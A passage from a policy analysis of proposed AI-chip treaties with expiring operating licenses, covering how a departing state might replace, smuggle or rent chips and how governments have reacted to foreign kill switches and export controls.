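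A chip whose design starts now might still be running in the mid-2030s, so relying on ECDSA alone for its lock would be a poor choice. Petrie proposed a mixture of algorithms in 2025 as an extra precaution, but it now looks like a basic requirement. A firmware lock could switch to a new algorithm through an update, but only if the chip's owner were still willing to install it.

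## Could a departing state replace locked chips with its own?

A state that could not unlock its chips might try to replace them. If it had its own chip factories, it could make new chips without a lock. The remaining treaty members could delay this but probably not prevent it. China has the best chance of replacing its chips this way, but even China would probably need years to make up a large loss. A state with no chip industry would have to smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad.

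### A lock on imports or a lock on every chip

If a treaty required the lock only in imported chips, a member with its own chip industry would keep making unlocked chips while it belonged to the treaty, and only its imported chips would stop working when it left. Such a treaty would leave a large share of the chips in China unlocked, since Huawei is now the largest supplier there.

Under a stricter treaty, every member's AI chips would need the lock, and inspectors would visit chip factories. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors visit at random to check that production lines were not making unregistered AI chips and that registered machines had not moved to another line. In factories that make the guarantee processor, they would also like some machines to need the treaty body's authorization before making any design other than that processor's.

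These checks would work fairly well while a state was still a member. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. But a state that has left the treaty no longer needs to hide its factories. It can expel the inspectors and make chips without the lock, and Aarne and Petrie concede that their system cannot stop this. They expect the change to be gradual, which would give other states time to react.

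How quickly the state could obtain unlocked chips of its own would depend partly on the type of lock. If the lock was in firmware, the state's own manufacturers could remove it from every chip they had made with a single update. Removing a lock built into the circuits would require factories to make new chips to a different design. JPMorgan estimates that Huawei's Ascend AI chips take about eight months from blank wafer to finished processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). A state that had not prepared for circuit locks would lose its locked chips within weeks and wait most of a year for the first replacements.

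Factories get less attention than chips in existing proposals. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include factory inspections and two include export controls on chipmaking equipment.

### Who controls the bottlenecks

An AI chip combines a processor, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor running. To make one, a company needs lithography machines to print the circuits, a factory that can use them, a supply of HBM, and a packaging plant to join the processor and memory. A few companies dominate each part of this supply chain.

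| Step | Leading companies | Home countries | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Unlikely to have its own until after 2030 |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC's circuits are about half as dense |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT and XMC are starting to expand |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Experienced companies with access to most of the tools |

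Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, therefore has to print fine circuits in several passes on older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

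TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used for most AI chips. Both estimates come from the website If Anyone Builds It, in the notes to a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

China is stronger in packaging than in any other step of chipmaking. Foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to Chinese firms for decades, and export controls do not cover much of the equipment for bonding one layer of circuits to another. Huawei plans to use that equipment to stack two layers of processor circuits, which would partly make up for SMIC's lower density, but it does not expect to do this in its AI chips until 2030.

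Aarne and Petrie point out that no country has the whole supply chain for leading AI chips. Even the United States depends on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories, so it would have trouble replacing locked chips if those suppliers stayed in the treaty and stopped selling to it.

### What China makes in 2026

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, published in September, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 the year before. Those 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s in rated arithmetic speed. Nvidia's output for the year equals about 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

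Huawei needed foreign parts to make some of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that 510,000 of the 1.5 million used HBM that Chinese companies had stockpiled or smuggled. Another 240,000 used Chinese HBM, and 750,000 used a slower type of memory that probably also came from Chinese factories. All 1.5 million chips add up to 880,000 H100 equivalents, and those with Chinese memory add up to about 500,000. The smaller figure is a better guide to what Huawei could make if a treaty's members cut off its supplies.

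Other Chinese companies add to the total. Cambricon was aiming to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. But it competes with Huawei for SMIC's limited capacity and also needs HBM.

The Ascend 950, Huawei's best chip, does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times next year. But the Ascend version with the fastest memory moves data about as quickly as an H100. That speed matters more for running a finished model than for training one.

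Software widens the gap in training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. Leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use more domestic chips to run the trained models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If the licenses on China's locked chips lapsed, China would probably recover its capacity to run existing models well before its capacity to train new ones.

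### Will China catch up?

Estimates of China's current output differ less than forecasts of its future output. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that if the United States sold China no chips and none were smuggled in, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. The Hudson Institute cites another Institute for Progress estimate, that Huawei would make 1% to 2% as much as the United States. The estimates cover different chips and use different units, but both put China's output at a few percent of America's or less.

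Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind in chip performance until at least 2030. It considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main limit on Huawei's output today. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM and stopped making chips with slower memory, its 2028 output would be about 1 million H100 equivalents, or 1% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's rough estimate for 2030, which uses optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, is 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but a departing state has to replace only the chips it lost, and output on that scale could do so within months.

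Others are more confident about China. The technology consultancy Futurum predicted in *Escape Velocity* that China's AI processors would break free of foreign constraints in 2027 or 2028. It noted that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI processors had grown almost fourteenfold in just over two years. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley thinks the effective gap is narrowing because companies can link many weaker chips into one powerful system. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, rejected Huang's claim in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

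Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Revenue can grow because prices rise, and Huawei recently raised the price of one Ascend chip by 60%, citing a component shortage. Linking more chips together makes each system stronger without increasing the number of chips the country can make. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought forward its next training chip by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. For a state trying to replace lost computing power, the number of chips it can make matters most. Epoch AI's forecast addresses that number most directly, though it is sensitive to how fast Chinese memory makers expand.

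### How long would replacement take?

Suppose the state in the earlier example has computing power equal to 1 million H100s and loses 700,000 H100s' worth when its licenses lapse. Its factories make unlocked chips equal to 200,000 H100s a year. If output stays constant, the state needs 3.5 years to make up the loss.

If output doubles every year, the state makes 200,000 chips in the first year and 400,000 in the second. At the third year's rate of 800,000, the last 100,000 take about six weeks, so the whole recovery takes a little over two years.

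By then, the rest of the world will have added more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. The table assumes that this growth, about 2.5-fold a year, continues.

| Growth in the state's output | Time to replace 700,000 | World sales per quarter by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 years | 25 times the level when it left |
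| Doubles every year | A little over 2 years | 7 times |
| 2.5-fold a year, like world sales | 2 years | 6 times |

Even in the fastest case, the state only regains the computing power it had when it left, and by then other countries are adding computing power six times as fast as they were at that time. If the treaty's purpose is to keep a departing state from taking the lead in AI, falling behind other countries may matter more than the computing power the state lost. But world sales may not keep growing so fast. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, although they are not statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next chips arrive.

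Chips also wear out or become obsolete. If they last five years, a factory making 200,000 a year can keep at most 1 million in service, so with constant output, the state's stock of chips would stop growing at about the level it had before the state left the treaty.

Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had about 2 million H100 equivalents on its territory at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total of 2.7 to 2.8 million, but the 2.7 million figure includes computing rented from Western companies. If 70% of the 2 million had been locked and their licenses had lapsed, China would have lost 1.4 million. If it produced 500,000 a year, it would need 2.8 years to replace them, or a little under two if output doubled every year.

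These calculations assume that all H100 equivalents are equally useful. Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably deliver less of their rated speed, and recovery would take longer than calculated.

### States that cannot make AI chips

A departing state with no chip industry would have no foreseeable date for replacing its locked chips with its own. China still lacks advanced lithography and enough memory, despite experienced companies and heavy state support, so a state without that base could not build a supply chain quickly. It would have to find a seller outside the treaty.

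Huawei is the most likely supplier. It has been exploring sales to Malaysia and Egypt, but it can't meet demand at home. In May, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Chinese suppliers had a severe shortage of AI chips to export. If China belonged to the treaty and kept its rules, the departing state would lose this source too. It would then have only its old unlocked chips, with no way to replace them as they aged.

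Licenses would therefore give members very different degrees of power over one another. Epoch AI's customs data imply that about 18% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is outside the United States and China. Most of the countries that hold this 18% could not replace locked chips on their own. The Netherlands and South Korea could not make complete AI chips either, but the Netherlands could respond to a lapse by withholding lithography machines from everyone else, and South Korea could withhold memory.

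### Smuggled chips and smuggled memory

Smuggling could in principle replace chips faster than domestic factories could. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers brought the equivalent of 480,000 H100s into China in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. At that rate, the state in the example could replace its 700,000 in about a year and a half.

The estimate is very uncertain. Epoch AI added up alleged cases in which chips left legitimate channels, and separately estimated how many chips dealers sold inside China. The alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 come to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. In one indictment, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI had to guess what share of the smuggling investigators had found, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.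 An analyst at ChinaTalk had earlier estimated the total through 2025 at 452,000, compared with Epoch AI's 660,000.

All these chips were unlocked. Once every new chip had a lock, smugglers could bring a departing state only older chips, chips from outside the treaty, or locked ones that would soon stop working. Expiring licenses were first meant to counter smuggling, and judging by the 2025 figures, they could make a considerable difference.

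Components are harder to control this way, because memory and unfinished processors need no license to work. A state with its own processor factories could smuggle high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and build unlocked chips around it. Epoch AI modeled an extreme case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies supplied to it. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100 equivalents to about 11 million. Epoch AI considers this implausible, since the memory alone would cost more than $40 billion. By the same arithmetic, smuggling only as much HBM as Huawei got from domestic suppliers would double its output.

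A state could also buy components legally before it left. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before US controls took effect in December 2024, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Huawei also got around export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million processor dies made by TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. A state planning to leave a treaty could stockpile components during its notice period, so inspectors would have to count memory and processor dies as well as finished chips.

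### Renting computing power abroad

A departing state's companies could also rent locked chips in a country that was still in the treaty. Those chips would keep running, because the treaty members would still license them.

Chinese companies already rent chips abroad on a large scale. Tan describes a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 in Japan. Both arrangements were legal under US law when Tan wrote. In January 2026 the House of Representatives again passed a bill that would let the government restrict such access, and the Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centers is meant to close part of this legal gap.

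*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 were commercially available to rent. The state in the example could replace its whole loss by renting less than 8% of those 9 million. But one contract the size of Tencent's would cover only about 5% of the loss, so the state would need many such deals, and other governments would probably notice.

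Treaty members could ban rentals to a state that had left, but only one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared restricts cloud access for states outside the agreement. MIRI's draft would allow rentals at first, because inspectors would still be monitoring the chips. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* suggest banning rentals later if necessary. A ban would be hard to enforce. Tan points out that customers can use shell companies to hide who they are and split a large training job among several data centers.

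Rented chips would also be a poor substitute for some purposes. The host government could cut off access at any time. Autonomous weapons and systems that make split-second battlefield decisions need chips on site, and a military might not want to send its secrets to a foreign data center. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent outside the United States because American intelligence agencies have more power to collect information at home.

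### Does the lock encourage states to make their own chips?

A government that knows other states can turn off its chips has a reason to build its own factories. The evidence on how strongly it would react comes from export controls, not treaties, and analysts disagree about it.

Tan warns that restricting cloud access, like earlier export controls, could push China to become self-sufficient faster. The United States could "pull this lever only once", because China would depend on it less afterward. The Institute for Progress expects that, whatever Washington does, China will build up its chip industry by requiring government bodies and important industries to buy Chinese chips. It thinks American chips would add to China's total supply without replacing domestic ones.

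Both could be right, since a government already committed to self-sufficiency can still spend more on it when it feels threatened. Huawei's current shortage supports the Institute for Progress on one point, because a company that can't make enough chips for its customers won't make fewer when some of them buy from Nvidia. That might change around 2030, if Chinese factories have spare capacity and must compete for buyers.

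A state's incentive to build chip factories would also depend on which chips the treaty required to have locks. If only imported chips had them, a state could make chips free of foreign control while still a member. If domestic chips needed locks too, a new factory would give the state no unlocked chips while it remained in the treaty. The incentive would then be weaker, but the factory would still make leaving easier and serve as insurance against an unfair shutdown.

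### Keeping any one state from making chips alone

Aarne and Petrie suggest in a footnote that states could spread the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make AI chips alone. One bloc might make the lithography machines, another the processors and a third the memory. Any state that left would then lose both its licenses and its means of replacing the chips.

The arrangement would also give each bloc a veto over everyone's future chips. A bloc that made all the memory could stop world production by leaving, although chips already in service would keep running. Governments are also moving away from shared supply chains. China wants to make every part itself, and it has good reason to. A study listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States. To accept a shared supply chain, China would have to give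 up factories it already has or leave some of the remaining ones unbuilt.

MIRI's draft treaty takes a more modest approach and is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. The treaty body would normally approve sales of AI chips between members, but there would be no such presumption for equipment. States outside the treaty could buy neither. According to the notes, AI chips are useful for only a few years, while equipment could make new chips for many. MIRI is especially worried that a country might join, build up a chip supply chain and then withdraw.

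This rule would most constrain states that have not yet built advanced chip factories. It would have less effect on China, which already has SMIC's plants and its own memory makers, but it could keep China from buying the lithography machines it still lacks. The rule would also burden members that stayed in the treaty, because they would have to keep buying chips from the few countries that already make them. If monitoring chip production proved impossible, MIRI's fallback would be to ban the production of new AI chips everywhere, which would also deprive members of the chips' peaceful uses.

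## How have governments reacted to foreign control over their technology?

Nobody has asked a government to run its AI chips under a lock that other states control. The best evidence about how a government would respond comes from disputes over other kinds of control. In some, a foreign government cut off a technology. In others, it could have done so but did not, or the buyer only suspected that it could.

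### China's questions about the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within US export limits. The US government had only recently let Nvidia resume selling the chip in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and it demanded an explanation and supporting documents from Nvidia.

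The regulator gave two reasons in its notice, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had reportedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. The regulator did not describe any flaw it had found in an H20. Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and no means of remote access or control.

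An American debate about what chips could do was therefore enough to prompt an official inquiry into chips already on sale. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors and had suggested using domestic chips and operating systems for the most sensitive posts. Researchers who publish detailed designs for chip locks may unintentionally make buyers suspect that existing chips have them.

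The summons was a mild step, not a penalty, and a company that failed to fix a security flaw would have faced a fine of at most 500,000 yuan, or roughly $70,000. Geopolitechs described a formal cybersecurity review as the greater danger to Nvidia. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, less than two months after the review began. Some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

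In Nvidia's case, Beijing informally pressured buyers. By August 12, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national security work by state enterprises or private companies.

Five months later, China let three of its largest technology companies buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. A Washington Examiner caption, citing Reuters, described this as a change of position as Beijing tried to balance its need for AI chips against support for its own industry.

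Chinese purchasing policy is an imperfect measure of how much Beijing feared a remote shutdown. American officials had publicly called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip and said that selling it would help to hold back Huawei, which made many people in China more skeptical of the deal. Beijing may have discouraged purchases out of pride or to help Chinese chipmakers, and used the alleged backdoor as a pretext. If it did take the risk seriously, it still accepted it in commercial data centers when it needed the chips. Under a treaty, a government might likewise allow locked chips for companies but refuse them for its army and ministries. It would also know that the chips had a lock, whereas Nvidia denied that the H20 had one.

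### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia answered at greater length in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) dates the post to early August. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Nvidia published it in English and Chinese and used it to urge American policymakers to drop proposals for disabling hardware.

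Reber argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who learned to use it could disable the machines that depend on the chips. Nvidia's processors run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as AI models. Reber accepts features such as remote wiping on a phone, because the owner chooses and controls them, but he considers a hardwired switch a flaw that the owner could not remove.

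Reber's main example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government recover the keys. Researchers found basic flaws in the system, and users trusted it less because the government had access.

Some of these objections would not apply to a treaty. Reber mostly attacks controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, and treaty members would know about the lock and have agreed to it. But an operating license is useless against a departing state unless the lock is beyond the owner's control, and Reber objects to that too.

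Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this, as it was trying to keep Chinese customers and avoid new American rules. Its opposition matters whatever the motive, because existing chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

### What the US Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, the legislation that worried Beijing, in May 2025. It has changed a good deal since then. The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the original bill, with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version Huizenga offered in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defense bill.

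| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement for exported AI chips | Location verification | Inspections, signed attestations, location signals or another reliable check against smuggling |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Stronger mechanisms later | The Commerce Department must require any it judges appropriate | The department may require them |
| Disabling chips | The department must study ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips function | No explicit mention of such a study, and no instruction to require a kill switch |

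Neither version requires anyone to disable a chip. The 2025 bill came closer, because it would have required the Commerce Department to adopt any method of modifying how a smuggled chip functions that it judged appropriate. Such modifications could include slowing or stopping the chip.

The 2026 text bars reading the section as directing the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) This is weaker than a ban, because it limits only what Congress is ordering the department to do, and another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. The definition of a security mechanism is also broad enough that a future secretary of commerce might claim discretion to include a disabling one. Opponents could reply that the section is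 about detecting smuggled chips and that Congress named kill switches to exclude them. No court has ruled on the question, since the text is not yet law.

The section does not apply to chips inside the United States or direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It would therefore not produce the kind of lock a treaty needs, though it could help with a census of chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Laiba Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out that the bill allows but does not require the department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman would make the records compulsory, partly because they could help verify a later treaty.

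In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected even to tracking requirements, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the government itself about $12 million through 2031, for ten extra staff.

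The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us. The vote came a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Supermicro over chip smuggling (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By mid-July, the bill was expected to be added to the Senate's defense bill along with two other chip measures, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office.

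On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach three chip export bills to the final defense package. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, but negotiators had not released the final text when Faisal wrote on December 4. Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century.

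American lawmakers have been willing to have foreign buyers' chips tracked, but have not required that anyone be able to turn them off. They have not proposed either measure for chips in the United States.

### The June 2026 shutoff and Europe's fears

The clearest case of a government cutting off AI abroad involved models rather than chips. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers but kept its other models running.

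Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is the primary account of the order. The order cited national security without giving details, and Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. After reviewing what it believed was the report behind the order, the company said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It complied but objected that the government had not followed a transparent process based on technical facts. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

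The interruption was brief, but it gave Europeans who were already worried a documented example to point to. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, Reiners (2026) considers those worries overblown. Reiners sees the order as a hasty response to a supposed security problem by officials whose only tool was export controls. A government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so in ways that hurt its own companies less.

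That is a reasonable reading of Washington's motives, but a buyer also has to consider what the supplier's government can do. European customers lost access within hours, with no notice and no say, over a dispute that didn't involve them. A treaty license would at least give a state days or weeks before its chips stopped. The state would also know in advance what conduct would lead to a lapse, if the treaty defined this clearly and the issuers kept to it.

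European governments kept using American technology. Later in June, the European Union joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains, after France dropped its objections. France had received informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips. The EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, also went to Washington to seek guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models. Reiners writes that Viola did not get even an informal guarantee, and that American controls on leading models have tightened since.

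The EU has also looked for alternatives. It is seeking a closer partnership with Canada, partly to strengthen both sides' bargaining position. Reiners thinks Europeans may also turn to Chinese open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw once users have downloaded them to run on their own machines. But these models still need chips, so operating licenses for chips would still affect users who no longer depended on a foreign AI company.

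### A government's fear of its own supplier

The US government has objected to a supplier's influence over AI it uses, even though the supplier was American. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

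On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

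The argument would apply more strongly to a chip license, because a foreign government's power to stop the processors is a far more obvious security risk than a domestic company's influence over its own software. An American administration that signed a treaty with expiring licenses would have to explain why it was giving rival states a kind of leverage it had fought to deny an American company.

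The case is weaker evidence about what the Pentagon feared. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. If that court was right, the security argument was at least partly a pretext. The appeals court decided only whether the government could lawfully treat such influence as a risk, not whether every government would do so or whether a negotiated safeguard could ever be enough.

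### The F-35

The record is longer for military equipment, and the best-known case is the F-35, the American stealth fighter that many US allies fly. In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, rumors spread that Washington could disable the aircraft remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 program office denied that any kill switch existed. Belgium's chief of defense and the Swiss defense ministry also rejected the idea, and no one has publicly produced evidence for it.

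The F-35's dependence on American support, by contrast, is well documented. Foreign operators draw spare parts from a shared global pool and receive software updates through the American-led program. Most also rely on facilities in the United States to prepare mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognize enemy radars and missiles. An air force that lost this support could keep flying for a time, but more of its aircraft would go out of service over time, and the mission data on the rest would become increasingly outdated. The decline would resemble the effect of expired licenses, though slower and much less predictable.

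Britain tried to limit its dependence on the United States before it bought any F-35 fighters. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Paul Drayson, told US senators that Britain could not buy the aircraft without the technology to operate and maintain them independently. The two governments signed a memorandum that December, and Britain stayed in the program. Britain had asked for enough knowledge and access to act alone, which is the opposite of what a treaty lock would offer. Still, its case shows that a close ally may accept considerable dependence once it has written assurances.

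The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program in July 2019 for buying the S-400, a Russian air defense system that Washington feared would gather information about the jet. Turkey had helped make parts for the F-35 and planned to buy about 100 of them. The United States kept the aircraft it had already built for Turkey, so it never had to disable one in Turkish hands.

Like a state leaving a treaty, Turkey knew that its choice would probably mean losing an important technology. It kept the Russian system anyway, continued developing its own fighter and, in October 2025, agreed to buy 20 Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain. The threat of losing the F-35 did not change Turkish policy, but Turkey was still waiting for deliveries. A state whose existing chips were about to stop working would face a more immediate loss.

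Other governments disagreed about what to do after the scare of 2025. Canada ordered a review of its planned purchase of 88 F-35s, and Portugal's defense minister questioned whether his country should buy any. Spain ruled the jet out that August. Denmark decided in October to order 16 more, despite an open dispute with Washington over Greenland. The F-35 had few equals, and Denmark already had the bases, training and crews for it. A government in that position can distrust its supplier and still conclude that switching would be worse.

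### Switching off one's own systems

Legislators in several countries have also discussed kill switches for domestic AI. In July 2026, a bipartisan US bill proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down the most powerful models. The bill would cover models that cost at least $100 million to train and impose fines of up to $20 million a day, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026).

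By contrast, the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. The title of Hale's (2026) report, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes an argument that a British switch would not protect the country from systems built in the United States. This is an objection to acting alone, so it does not count against an agreement covering several countries.

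Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), find it dangerously unclear who would use a purely domestic kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Treaty members would have to answer the same questions together, without a common court or legislature to correct a mistake.

Support for a domestic switch is poor evidence that a state would accept a foreign one. A domestic switch gives a government the power to shut down its own companies' models when it chooses, and its legislature can take that power away. If a government lets others withhold licenses for its chips, it gives up power that it may not be able to recover when it most wants to. American politicians could consistently support the July bill and reject a treaty that let Beijing stop chips in Texas.

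The distinction between a domestic safety measure and a foreign kill switch is less clear for a model's users in other countries. If the United States shut down an American model under its own law, customers in Europe would lose it too, as they did in June.

### Control without reciprocity

In almost all of these disputes, only one side controlled the technology. China could question Nvidia and steer its companies toward other chips, but it could not stop chips in the United States. European officials could ask for guaranteed access, and Turkey could buy from other suppliers. None of them could respond to a shutoff by disabling the same technology for the other side, whereas members of a treaty with cross-signed licenses could.

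None of these governments had agreed in advance to a rule under which they would lose a working technology. The British memorandum is the closest to a negotiated arrangement, and its purpose was to protect the buyer's independence. These cases therefore do not show whether governments would accept automatic disablement if the terms were reciprocal.

These cases may also exaggerate how strongly governments object to dependence. A dispute produces summonses, lawsuits and headlines, while a ministry that renews a contract for foreign software attracts no attention. Denmark's second order of fighters and China's purchases of the H200 became news largely because of the quarrels that came before them. A fair sample would include many governments that knew a foreign supplier could cut them off and never objected.

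## On what terms might a sovereign state accept automatic disablement?

Governments have tolerated a good deal of dependence on foreign technology. A treaty with expiring licenses would require them to accept that dependence in writing and in advance, and to accept that if they left, they could not stop their chips from being disabled.

### The case for refusing

A government that signed would give other states the power to halt computers in its hospitals, banks, factories and armed forces. It could lose that computing power without breaking the treaty, by using its right to withdraw. A state normally leaves an arms control treaty because it believes its security is in danger, so the loss would weaken it when it already felt threatened.

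Governments are willing to join treaties partly because they have the right to leave. If leaving would do too much damage, a state cannot use that right in practice, and the members who control renewal can press it to accept changes it would never have agreed to when it joined. A state also cannot know in advance how much damage a lapse would do. A lapse that would be a nuisance in 2026 might stop much of its economy in 2036, and the ministers who signed would have committed their successors to that risk.

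For example, in 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Under the plan, no state could have vetoed the punishment of violators.

Aarne and Petrie, who support hardware controls, think many key states could find chip-enforced rules unacceptable merely because a rival might secretly unlock its own chips while everyone else's stayed restricted.

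Poorer countries have a further reason for suspicion, since they already depend on foreign data centers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of cloud regions, the areas in which cloud companies group their data centers. Only 30 countries had regions with AI chips. The United States and China together had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to AI without offering an alternative deepens this dependence.

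### The case for agreeing

Automatic disablement is attractive first because it is reciprocal. A member gives up some control over its own chips and gains some over its rivals' chips. The buyers in the F-35 and Nvidia disputes could get no such control in return. The bargain is good for states that are behind in AI but poor for the leader, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that the states behind could offer the leader concessions to join. They also think states might let a large majority restrict a single member if none of them could predict which member it would be.

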